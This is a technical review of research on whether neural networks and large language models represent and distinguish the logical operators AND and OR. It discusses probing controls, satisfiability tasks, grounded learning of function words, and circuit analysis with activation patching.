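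The same idea suits AND and OR well. Since "p ∨ q" is true in three of the four truth-table rows and "p ∧ q" in one, a probe that reads only the operator gets 75 per cent of truth values right. A researcher could shuffle the truth values separately among the AND sentences and among the OR sentences. This probe would score about the same on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be about zero.

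Probing an untrained network tests whether the probe and the architecture are enough to produce the result without training. Wu and colleagues ruled this out for their probes, but the control can't show that the trained network has learned truth conditions. Training might only have made the network encode the symbols more clearly, and the probe might then have learned to evaluate them.

A weak trained model can expose shortcuts in the data. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined a test whose results other researchers had taken as evidence that LSTMs represent syntax. The test briefly trains a language model on sentences of one type, such as those with a certain kind of relative clause, then checks whether new sentences of that type become more predictable than sentences of other types.

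Kodner and Gupta gave the test to an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it and can't represent hierarchical structure. It showed the expected effect for six of the seven sentence types. So did an LSTM that was given brief extra training on sentences with their words in random order. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but both models would have passed because the test had no minimum effect size.

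This was a test of behaviour, but the same check applies to probes. For example, it would have revealed the problem with the simplest corpora that Traylor and colleagues set aside, where a model could have separated AND from OR by counting neighbouring symbols.

### Changing the meanings and retraining the probe

A probe can succeed even when the network only keeps a record of the symbols, because the probe itself can learn to interpret them. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They keep the network's hidden states, change what the symbols mean, and train a new probe to predict the results under the new meanings. If the states contain only a record of the symbols, the new probe should do as well as the old one.

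Their language has five operations for controlling a robot called Karel on an eight-by-eight grid: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. In the training text, each program comes after five pairs of grids, which show the robot's world before and after the program runs. The text never includes the states in between.

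They trained a Transformer with 350 million weights on this text from scratch. Given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that produced the right results 92.4 per cent of the time. While it wrote, they tested whether probes could recover three facts about the robot after each operation: its position relative to the start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

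For the control, Jin and Rinard used two sets of altered meanings. One exchanges "turn left" and "turn right". The other reassigns all five operations, so that "turn right" means "move", for example, and "move" means "turn left". These are the scores for the robot's current state, in per cent:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
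| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with altered meanings. Jin and Rinard argue that random labels couldn't have tested this, because such labels destroy the structure that would let a probe work through a program step by step. They conclude that the hidden states contain more than a syntactic record, and that the model learned something about the meaning of programs from predicting text.

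The evidence for this is weaker than the last column suggests. Putting down or picking up a marker doesn't change any of the three facts that the probes predict. After the full reassignment, every operation is a turn or a move, so the new probes have a harder task whatever the network represents. Exchanging left and right is a fairer comparison, and the strongest probe loses only 1.7 points there.

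The grids in the prompt may also explain part of that loss. The final grids show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, and a plain record of the text would include them. This would help the original probe, especially near the end of a program, but not the new one. Jin and Rinard found that the gap between the two probes grew as the model got better at writing correct programs, and they take this as support for their conclusion. The final grids could also explain the growing gap. Only a correct program ends in the state they show, so they would become more useful to the original probe as the model improved. Probing the model on programs without final grids would help separate the two explanations.

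To apply the control to AND and OR, a researcher could train two probes on a network's hidden states for the same set of formulas. The first would learn the usual truth values, and the second would learn the truth values the formulas have when ∧ means OR and ∨ means AND. If the network stores only the symbols, the two probes should do equally well, provided that AND and OR are equally common. If the first probe did better, that would suggest that the network had done some of the evaluation, using the usual truth tables.

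The formulas need to be nested. If a formula has only one operator, and the network represents p, q and the operator in separate coordinates, a linear probe can score 100 per cent on either set of truth values, even if the network has also computed the usual value.

The exchange must also keep true and false in place. If it exchanged them along with AND and OR, every formula's truth value would be reversed, by duality. The second probe could then use the first probe's direction with the sign changed, and the scores would match whatever the network represented. For the same reason, the set must include formulas whose truth value stays the same when only AND and OR are exchanged.

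### Vector operations for NOT, AND and OR

In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for operations on vectors that do what NOT, AND and OR do to meanings, rather than testing whether a classifier can detect an operator. They trained two networks to play a communication game without any language. The speaker network receives up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and sends the listener network a message of 64 numbers. The listener receives the objects without the marks and has to pick out the targets.

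To determine what a message means, Andreas and Klein gave the listener the same message with many other collections of objects and recorded which objects it picked. The results gave a table of the message's truth conditions. They made similar tables for phrases people had written for the game, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle", using each phrase's logical formula. They treated a message and a phrase as equivalent if their tables matched.

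They then collected pairs of messages, f and f′, whose matching phrases were negations of each other, and looked for the matrix N that brought Nf as close as possible to f′. For AND and OR they used triples and fitted a matrix M so that

Mf + Mf′ ≈ f″

where f″ is the message that matches the combined phrase. They fitted M separately for AND and for OR. On new messages, they applied the operation and checked whether the listener treated the result as logic predicts. The baseline here predicts that the listener accepts only exact copies of the original targets.

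| Operation | Objects classified as predicted | Whole tables as predicted | Baseline: objects | Baseline: whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 97% | 45% | 50% | 3% |
| OR | 92% | 19% | 58% | 1% |
| AND | 90% | 37% | 81% | 1% |

This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the listener's behaviour determines whether an operation worked. It clearly supports the claim for NOT. For AND, the fitted operation beats the baseline by only nine points on single objects, but by much more on whole tables.

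However, Andreas and Klein don't report how often the operation fitted for OR gave the results that AND predicts, or the reverse. This is the comparison that matters most for the conjunction-disjunction problem. Without it, we can't tell how much of each score comes from objects that fit only one of the two phrases, where AND and OR differ.

They conclude that AND and OR are "not everywhere well approximated as linear", and the threshold example suggests why. In this example, a message has one number for each kind of object, where +1 means "accept" and −1 means "reject", and the listener accepts positive numbers. Multiplying by −1 gives NOT exactly. But adding two messages gives 0, which is on the boundary, for every object that fits only one of the phrases. AND has to lower that result and OR has to raise it, and the formula above has no constant term to do this. The matrix could do so only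 if the messages themselves contained something like a constant.

The networks also learned from a task about objects, so the experiment doesn't show what a model can learn from form alone.

### Truth probes on new kinds of sentence

Another approach is to train a probe to recognise true statements using only simple ones, such as "Bangkok is in Thailand", and then test it on statements joined by "and" or "or". The training data contains no compound statements, so the probe can't learn the truth tables itself. If it still classifies compound statements correctly, the model has probably worked out whether they are true and stored the result in the same way as for simple statements.

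Probe results need to be broken down by truth-table row. Suppose the model averages the truth of the two parts, whatever word joins them. The probe then gives the same answer for "p and q" as for "p or q". If it accepts sentences with exactly one true part, it gets every OR sentence right but only half of the AND sentences. If it rejects them, it does the reverse. Either way it scores 75 per cent when all rows are equally common, even though the model does not distinguish between the two words.

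The XOR results also make a failure to transfer hard to interpret. Suppose a model represents both the truth of a sentence and the XOR of that truth with "the sentence contains 'or'". In a training set without "or", the two features are identical, so the probe learns a mixture of both. On sentences with "or", the features have opposite values. If they are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe falls to chance, even though the model represents truth.

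Marks notes that probes usually transfer better than this argument predicts, perhaps because XORs are weaker than the features they combine. In his data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Transfer from plain statements to negated ones was weaker, so such probes may not extend well to other operators.

The most thorough recent transfer tests concern grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. They used a mass-mean probe, which takes the average vector for grammatical sentences, subtracts the average for ungrammatical ones and uses the difference as its direction:

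θ = μ₁ − μ₀

They first shift all vectors so that their overall mean is zero, then classify a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. A set-up counts as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher, and at least five percentage points higher, than that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

Li and Kim fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each targeting a particular rule of English grammar. It succeeded on 13 per cent of the sets for the smallest model and 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B. When they fitted a probe to a single set, it often worked on other kinds of grammatical error too, though less accurately.

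A further control was to probe the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there should be no signal, and the probes found none. The equivalent test for logic would probe "p ∧ q" and "p ∨ q" just before q. If q is equally likely to be true or false, p and the operator determine the truth value half the time, as when p is true and the operator is OR. The probe can only guess in the other cases, so its best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, and a higher score would mean that something in the data predicts q.

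A mass-mean probe also removes some of the freedom in the threshold example, because its threshold is fixed at the overall mean. For AND, the true cases average (1, 1) and the false ones average (⅓, ⅓). For OR, the averages are (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 0). The difference is (⅔, ⅔) for both operators, and the two rows where p and q differ lie exactly on the boundary. So if the state stores only p and q, the probe can't give the right answers for both AND and OR. (For XOR, the two averages are the same, so the probe has no direction.) This makes the probe useful for testing operators, although it will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

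### Features that carry little variance

A network can use two features equally and still represent one of them far more strongly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to output two properties of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that isn't. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step treats them the same way. Yet the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5 per cent.

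Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early account for more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part is that a network can compute a nonlinear function such as XOR in several ways, which produce patterns that no linear transformation can convert into each other. A large network can use several of them at once, which spreads the feature thinly over many dimensions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), showed similar effects when one feature was more common in the training data.

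AND and OR are duals, so they are equally complex, and complexity alone shouldn't favour either of them. But if a corpus contains more ANDs than ORs, a network might represent the result of AND more strongly, even while computing both correctly. The contrast is likely to be larger between the identity of the operator, which is in the input, and the truth value of a long formula, which the network has to compute in several nonlinear steps.

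Methods that compare whole vectors can miss a difference between AND and OR if the network represents it along a direction with little variance. Cosine similarity, which Traylor and colleagues used for their nearest-neighbour test, is influenced most by the directions in which the vectors vary most. Synonyms might therefore not be nearest neighbours, even though later layers could still use the difference. A trained probe can detect a weak direction if it has enough examples, but this makes controls for memorisation more important.

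Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is correct, but the intermediate values look unrelated to it. Nobody suggests that language models work like this, but the example shows that patterns of activity can, in principle, look nothing like the computation they carry out. The masked network is a milder case, because it could fill in truth values correctly even though a simple probe found nothing. For their own purposes, Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern a representation only if it can be reliably decoded and an intervention on it succeeds.

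## What outputs can show about an operator

When a network answers questions about formulas directly, as Wu and colleagues' networks did by filling in T or F, there is no probe that could have computed part of the answer. But a network can give right answers while using the wrong operator, especially when a question has several right answers.

### Finding an assignment that makes a formula true

In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema trained networks to take a formula and write an assignment that makes it true. The formulas are in Polish notation, which puts each operator before its parts, so it needs no brackets. For example, ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) becomes "& ! a | b c". An answer can leave out a variable whose value makes no difference. The target answer for this formula is a = 0, b = 1, but a = 0, c = 1 also counts as correct.

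The formulas come from a dataset by Hahn and colleagues, who generated a million random satisfiable formulas and used a conventional solver to find one assignment for each. The formulas have 5 to 35 symbols and at most five variables. Besides NOT, AND and OR, they contain XOR (⊕) and IFF (↔), which is true when both parts have the same truth value. The networks learn from both the formulas and these assignments, so the experiment doesn't test what they could learn from form alone.

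Langedijk and colleagues found that the second part of an operator in the training data was on average twice as long as the first (5.5 symbols against 2.7). A Transformer trained on this data solved 94.5 per cent of new formulas, but only 56.6 per cent when the two parts of each operator were swapped. The swap never changes the truth value, because all four two-place operators are symmetric, so the model must have relied on the order of the symbols, which the first test did not show. The researchers rebalanced the data by flipping half of the subformulas at random, and a Transformer trained on the new version scored about 94.5 per cent with or without the swap.

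The study compared four encoders, which turn the formula into hidden states. A Transformer decoder then writes the answer from those states. The first encoder is a plain Transformer that receives each symbol's position in the string, and the second is a Transformer that receives each symbol's position in the formula's tree structure. The third, a graph convolutional network (GCN), passes information only between an operator and its parts. The fourth is an LSTM. The table gives the percentage of correct assignments.

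| Encoder | Weights in the whole network | New formulas | Formulas longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.8 million | 94.1 | 66.2 |
| Transformer, tree positions | 1.8 million | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| GCN | 0.9 million | 87.0 | 72.3 |
| LSTM | 1.4 million | 89.7 | 74.7 |

The task is easier than these scores suggest. For the average formula in the validation set, half of all complete assignments are correct. About a quarter of the formulas have OR as their main operator, and for these a network can solve one side and ignore the other.

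### Right answers from the wrong operator

Suppose a network treats OR as AND. Given ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), it produces an assignment that satisfies ¬a ∧ (b ∧ c), namely a = 0, b = 1, c = 1. This answer is correct because it also satisfies the original formula. If a network instead answered a = 0, c = 1, we could rule out the confusion, because that answer leaves b unspecified and so doesn't guarantee that b ∧ c is true.

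The positions of the ORs in a formula predict when this confusion stays hidden. Any assignment that satisfies b ∧ c also satisfies b ∨ c, so replacing OR with AND makes that part of the formula harder to satisfy. AND and OR pass this effect on to the whole formula, while NOT reverses it. If every OR is under an even number of NOTs (including zero) and not inside XOR or IFF, every assignment that satisfies the altered formula also satisfies the original. The network can then go wrong only if the altered formula has no satisfying assignment. If the ORs are under an odd number of NOTs, the altered formula is easier to satisfy, and some of its solutions can be wrong for the original.

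The table shows what happens if a network treats OR as AND but is otherwise perfect.

| Formula | The same formula with AND for OR | Is the network's assignment correct? | Does it judge satisfiability correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) | ¬a ∧ (b ∧ c) | Always | Yes |
| a ∨ ¬a | a ∧ ¬a | It finds none | No |
| ¬(b ∨ c) | ¬(b ∧ c) | In one of three complete assignments | Yes |
| (b ⊕ c) ∧ ((b ∨ c) ↔ d) | (b ⊕ c) ∧ ((b ∧ c) ↔ d) | Never | Yes |

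The formula a ∨ ¬a exposes the error only if the network can answer "unsatisfiable". Langedijk and colleagues' networks could not, because their main training data had no unsatisfiable formulas. If a network has to give a value for a, either value is correct. The third formula, ¬(b ∨ c), is true only when b and c are both false. If the network treats ∨ as AND, one false variable is enough, so it may answer "b = 0, c = 1" or just "b = 0". Both are wrong, but it could still happen to give the correct answer, "b = 0, c = 0".

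The first half of the last formula requires exactly one of b and c to be true. The second half then forces d to be true on the OR reading and false on the AND reading, so the value of d shows which operator the network used.

By duality, treating AND as OR can cause errors on a ∧ b but not on its negation. The network may answer a ∧ b with just a = 1, which is wrong. But it treats ¬(a ∧ b) as ¬(a ∨ b) and answers a = 0, b = 0, which is correct. A test therefore needs both operators, each with and without a NOT in front.

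Langedijk and colleagues also built a test set of 8,301 shorter formulas from templates, and it meets this requirement. It includes formulas that apply NOT to AND and to OR, and formulas such as E ∨ (e ∧ ¬e), which become unsatisfiable if OR is treated as AND. Networks trained on the full dataset solved at least 97.5 per cent of these formulas, and at least 99 per cent of those with NOT applied to OR. Some of the formulas may also have appeared in the training data, but scores this high are good evidence that these networks did not systematically confuse AND with OR.

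### NOT before an operator it never preceded in training

The main experiment tested whether the networks could apply an operator in combinations absent from their training data. For each of seven combinations, the researchers trained new networks on data without it, then tested them on template formulas that contained it. For NOT applied to AND, OR or XOR, they rewrote the training formulas as equivalent ones, such as ¬a ∧ ¬b for ¬(a ∨ b), so the networks could still learn from formulas with the same truth conditions.

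Random guessing would solve about 26 per cent of the template set as a whole. These are the percentages of correct answers on each missing combination:

| Missing from training | Transformer | Transformer, tree positions | GCN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT applied to OR | 18 | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| NOT applied to AND | 35 | 69 | 84 | 70 |
| NOT applied to XOR | 25 | 59 | 61 | 71 |
| NOT applied to the variable b | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
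| AND with a negated first part | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| AND applied to XOR | 97 | 89 | 76 | 92 |
| IFF with a negated part | 98 | 85 | 89 | 96 |

The plain Transformer handled new combinations almost perfectly unless they involved NOT in front of another operator. Tree positions roughly doubled its score for NOT applied to AND and to XOR, but didn't help with NOT applied to OR and lowered the scores in the last two rows. Performance on formulas without the missing combination stayed the same.

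To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers removed the NOT from each test formula and compared the answers. In 49 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the operator, the plain Transformer got the original formula wrong and gave the same answer without the NOT. It had apparently learned to negate particular operators without learning a general rule for negation. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that Transformers may be unable to learn some systematic rules from next-word prediction alone. The experiment supports this only for small networks under unusual conditions, since hardly any real corpus would omit every case of NOT before OR.

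Three of the four architectures did much better with NOT before AND than with NOT before OR, and luck could be part of the reason. Counting partial assignments, a formula with two variables has eight possible answers. Five are correct for ¬(a ∧ b), but only one is correct for ¬(a ∨ b).

A hidden confusion between AND and OR would produce the same pattern. A network trained without NOT before OR has still seen NOT before AND. If it treats ¬(a ∨ b) as ¬(a ∧ b), it will often be wrong. If a network trained without NOT before AND treats ¬(a ∧ b) as ¬(a ∨ b), it will answer a = 0, b = 0, which is always correct.

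The published examples are mixed. Given ¬(e ∨ c), the LSTM answered e = 0, which would be correct for ¬(e ∧ c). Given ¬(e ∧ b), the GCN made both variables false, which is what ¬(e ∨ b) would require. But the LSTM and the Transformer with tree positions answered b = 0, e = 1, which would be wrong for ¬(e ∨ b). The researchers tested a related idea, that the networks behave as if NOT and the next operator had changed places, and found that ignoring NOT explained the mistakes better. But 26 per cent of the LSTM's answers to ordinary validation formulas with NOT before OR were wrong both with and without the NOT, so ignoring it can't be the whole explanation. A formula such as ¬(a ∧ b) ∧ (a ∨ b) would help settle the question, because it rules out making both variables false, an answer that satisfies ¬(a ∧ b) even if the network treats AND as OR.

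### Predicting strings and recognising a language

A recogniser is a machine that accepts the strings in a language and rejects all others. Formal language theory uses recognisers to rank languages by difficulty. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, point out that in many experiments researchers instead train networks to predict the next symbol or turn one string into another, then draw conclusions about recognition.

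The difference between recognising a language and modelling it matters for AND and OR. A recogniser for the language of satisfiable formulas, from which Traylor and colleagues drew their Truthfulness corpus, has to accept (p ∨ ¬p) and reject (p ∧ ¬p). A language model only assigns probabilities, and a long satisfiable formula can easily be less probable than a short contradiction, so no single cut-off would separate satisfiable formulas from contradictions. Langedijk and colleagues' networks have a third task, in which they have to find a solution but never have to decide whether one exists.

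Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers, each with about 64,000 weights, to accept or reject strings from 18 formal languages. Half of their candidates for negative examples were random strings, and the other half were valid strings with a few random edits. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500.

Some results reversed those of Delétang and colleagues, who had trained networks to turn one string into another. In that earlier work, recurrent networks did very well on a task called Even Pairs and Transformers struggled. The new experiments instead used networks as recognisers, which for Even Pairs had to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose first and last symbols match. Transformers averaged 99 per cent accuracy, LSTMs 83 and simple recurrent networks 60. The networks in the two studies also differed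 in other ways, such as their number of layers, so the new task may not explain the whole reversal. Extra training tasks had mixed effects. Learning to predict which symbols could come next was crucial for the simple recurrent networks on Even Pairs, while language modelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy at recognising strings with an odd number of 1s.

None of the 18 languages is propositional logic, but one finding is relevant to it. Butoi and colleagues found that the Transformer performed worst on invalid strings only one or two edits away from a valid one, though they examined this on only two languages. Changing ∨ to ∧ in (p ∨ ¬p) is such an edit, and random negative examples would rarely include the resulting string.

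Recognising satisfiable formulas is a weak test of whether a network distinguishes AND from OR. As the earlier table shows, a network that treats OR as AND still classifies three of the four formulas correctly. Asking the network whether a formula is true under a given assignment would reveal more, because AND and OR have different values when exactly one operand is true.

### Learning "and" and "or" from pictures

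A question about a picture pairs a sentence with a scene that can make it true or false. Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2023), in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, trained networks to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. The networks were given 70,000 pictures and about 700,000 questions with answers, but no definitions of the words. They answered 97.7 per cent of the validation questions correctly.

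In the training data, "or" appears only in counting questions, such as "How many things are blue cubes or small cylinders?" If a picture has two blue cubes and three small cylinders, the answer is 5. If "or" meant AND, the answer would be 0, because nothing is both a cube and a cylinder. The pictures and answers therefore provide evidence about truth conditions that the questions alone would not, so Bender and Koller's argument about learning from form alone doesn't apply.

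The researchers tested five trained networks on new yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there cubes that are purple or rubber?" The networks did better than chance with both "and" and "or". With "or", they did well when neither description applied but worse when exactly one applied.

The networks also drifted towards an exclusive "or". "Or" is always inclusive in the training data, and at first the networks mostly answered "yes" when both descriptions applied. As training went on, they increasingly answered "no", and three of the five eventually did so more than half the time. A test on only the mixed rows, where exactly one description applies, would have missed this because the correct answer there is "yes" for both inclusive and exclusive "or".

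Portelance and colleagues attribute the drift to competition from "and", which may lead the networks to expect opposite answers for the two words. When they removed every question containing "and" from the training data, the new networks handled the mixed cases well and gave inclusive answers about 70 per cent of the time. This supports their explanation, but removing those questions also changed the mix of question types. A third experiment fits the explanation less well, because all five networks preferred the inclusive reading even though "and" was over nine times as common as "or", as in speech addressed to children.

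The counting questions might also provide too little evidence against an exclusive "or". In the example with cubes and cylinders, the inclusive and exclusive readings both give 5, since no object fits both descriptions. The answers differ only when the picture contains an object that fits both. Portelance and colleagues don't report how common such cases are.

### Large models on satisfiability problems

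Most recent tests of large models on propositional logic use formulas that join clauses with AND. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with OR, as in (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ w). Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is called 3-SAT if each clause has three entries and 2-SAT, a much easier problem, if each has two.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on 3-SAT. With 75 variables and relatively few clauses, nearly all random formulas are satisfiable, and most models were close to 100 per cent accurate. When there were so many clauses that almost no formula was satisfiable, most models' accuracy fell towards zero because they answered "satisfiable" nearly every time.

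To correct for the habit of answering "satisfiable", Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by one small edit, and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50 per cent of the individual formulas right, but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of the pairs right on average.

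OpenAI's GPT-5 got 79 per cent of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35 per cent, but only about a fifth of the runs finished. Models not designed for extended reasoning mostly scored below 20 per cent with 25 or more variables, while their ordinary accuracy stayed around 50 per cent. On 2-SAT, GPT-5 still did well with up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

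The bias towards "satisfiable" could come from a model treating the ANDs between clauses as ORs, since satisfying any one clause would then be enough. It could also come from a model finding the search too hard and guessing "satisfiable". It can't come from treating the ORs inside clauses as ANDs. A model that did this would call almost every large formula unsatisfiable, because nearly every variable occurs both with and without a NOT.

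The assignments can help to separate the two explanations. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer et al., 2026) scores the verdict and the assignment separately on 2-SAT problems. On one family of satisfiable formulas with ten clauses, a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave the right verdict every time but a valid assignment only 1.7 per cent of the time. On unsatisfiable formulas of the same length, its verdict was right in just 1.7 per cent of cases. Its perfect score on the satisfiable formulas is therefore almost no evidence of how well it understands the operators. Counting how many clauses its wrong assignments satisfy could help to test whether it mistakes AND for OR. Random guesses would satisfy about three-quarters of the clauses in ordinary 2-SAT, whereas a model that made this mistake would need to satisfy only one,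 and any others would be satisfied by chance.

That paper also states the problems in everyday language, with sentences such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team". Many readers would take this "or" as exclusive. A model that read it that way could still produce valid assignments, because any assignment that satisfies an exclusive "or" also satisfies an inclusive one. The mistake would appear only when the exclusive reading made the whole problem unsatisfiable.

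Low scores on large problems are just as hard to interpret. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave large models a grammar and asked whether it could generate a particular string. Most models did well on small grammars, but on larger ones all of them, including OpenAI's o3, fell to nearly 50 per cent accuracy, the level of guessing. As the problems got harder, some models wrote shorter chains of reasoning and switched from applying the rules to guessing. They could evidently apply the rules in small cases, so their failures on large ones don't show that they misunderstood the rules. Similarly, a model could understand AND and OR but fail on formulas with 50 variables.

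Zhang and colleagues' edits never swap AND and OR, but their method would suit the conjunction-disjunction problem well. For example, (b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) is satisfiable, but changing the first operator gives (b ∧ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), which is not. A model that treated that operator the same way in both formulas could not classify both correctly. Formulas this small also require little search, so errors would more likely come from the operators.

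A perfect score on such pairs would show that a model's answers depend correctly on the operator, at least for formulas of that kind. It wouldn't show that the model had learned this from form alone, because developers also train large models on worked answers. It also wouldn't show how the model reached its answers. Zhang and colleagues told the models to work step by step, so a model might write out a truth table and look up the answer, whereas a smaller network might compute the same result without writing out any steps.

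## Interventions on models that process logic

When a network answers without writing out any steps, researchers can study how it reached the answer by intervening on its internal states. The usual method is activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mostly prefer it to deleting states, because a state holds many kinds of information at once and copying from a well-chosen run changes only one of them.

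### Copying a state from OR to AND

Suppose a network is given that p is true and q is false, and it answers "true" to "p OR q" and "false" to "p AND q". A researcher copies the network's state at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to "true", the copied state contained information that makes the two answers differ. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where that information is.

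The test needs inputs for which AND and OR give different answers, so exactly one of p and q must be true. If both are true or both are false, the AND run and the OR run end in the same answer. A researcher could then replace every state in one run with the states from the other without changing the answer, so an unchanged answer would not show where the network represents the operator.

Even on a mixed row, a changed answer doesn't prove that the copied state carries the operator. By the later layers the network has worked out its answer, so the copied state may hold only the answer "true", which would have the same effect. Copying states from runs with other truth values shows whether a state carries the operator or just the answer. The table gives the expected answer to "p AND q", with p true and q false, after the network receives a state from one of three other runs.

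| Run that supplies the state | State carries the operator | State carries the finished answer | State carries the values of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p OR q, p true, q false | true | true | false |
| p OR q, both false | true | false | false |
| p AND q, both true | false | true | true |

A probe might decode all three kinds of information from the same state, whereas patching tests which of them the network uses.

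Patching only detects what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the parts of the network that deal with the person, but not the parts that determine the answer should be a country. Likewise, if two prompts contain the same operator but different truth values, patching between them traces the truth values but not the operator.

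### Circuits for "A or B implies C"

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for the attention heads that Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B use to solve short logic problems. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the model has to find the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, it has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". The researchers analysed only the first letter of the proof, because the model must find the right rule and fact before it can choose that letter.

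In the main test, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D. Patching identified four families of attention heads, which find the relevant rule, move information about it to the end of the prompt, process the facts and select the answer, respectively. The researchers let only these heads, 13 in Gemma-2-9B, run normally and held all the others at their values for the other question. Gemma-2-9B kept 94 per cent of its usual preference for the correct letter, and Mistral-7B kept 98 per cent. When they also held one of the four families in Gemma-2-9B at its values for the other question, the model kept at most 17 per cent of that preference, and for three of the four families it preferred the wrong letter.

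This is strong evidence that the heads respond to the question, but it provides little evidence about how the models process OR. The two smaller models were given only the OR version of the problem, so the operator was the same in every pair of prompts. A model could choose the right letter by finding the relevant rule and citing a variable that the facts mark as true, without representing the truth table for OR.

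With Gemma-2-27B, which had to handle both operators, Hong and colleagues did exchange "or" and "and". When A is true and B is false, the proof for OR starts with "A is true", because one true part is enough, while the proof for AND starts with "B is false", because one false part blocks the conclusion. They left out the rows where A and B have the same value, because the correct first letter is then not unique.

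Two heads in layer 23 attended to the word "and" or "or" and had the strongest direct effects on the heads that select the answer. Hong and colleagues call them logical-operator heads. The name may be right, but both runs used the same truth values, as in the first row of the table above, so a head that carried "cite A" would have passed the test just as well as one that carried OR. The two heads also attended to the relevant facts, which makes this alternative more plausible. Position is another possible cue, because the published description lists the truth values as true, then false. If the researchers always kept that order, OR always went with the first variable and AND with the second.

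Hong and colleagues add that such heads don't seem to exist, or to matter much, in the 9B model. But they tested that model only on OR problems, and patching between two prompts that both contain "or" can't reveal a head that distinguishes "or" from "and".

### Eleven laws of logic in four models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) started from this circuit analysis and asked more broadly how models organise the work across layers, and whether different models do it in the same way. They studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems built from 11 laws of propositional logic.

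In a one-step problem, the model is given the values of A and B and must evaluate a formula such as (¬A or ¬B). A two-step problem first defines a new variable by a formula, then combines it with another variable. The model must answer "true" or "false" immediately. This task suits the conjunction-disjunction problem better than one where the model outputs the first letter of a proof, because the output is the truth value itself.

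Besides patching, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a state with an average and so removes most of what is specific to it. They describe four mechanisms:

- The models process the facts mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers.
- Information gathers at the tokens that end each part of the prompt, such as the truth value that ends a fact.
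- The states at the facts continue to affect the answer in later layers, more so for harder problems. The correlation with difficulty averaged 0.449 over the eight combinations of model and prompt order.
- Different attention heads mark boundaries ("splitting"), move information within a part ("transmission") and look up truth values ("fact retrieval").

The order of the stages was the same in all four models, and it survived when the researchers put the formula before the facts.

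To measure the importance of the heads, they subtracted the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one, then recorded how far ablation lowered the difference. These are the changes for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

| Heads ablated | Top 8 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| All three kinds mixed | −0.39 | −0.81 |
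| Random heads from outside the three groups | +0.02 | +0.04 |

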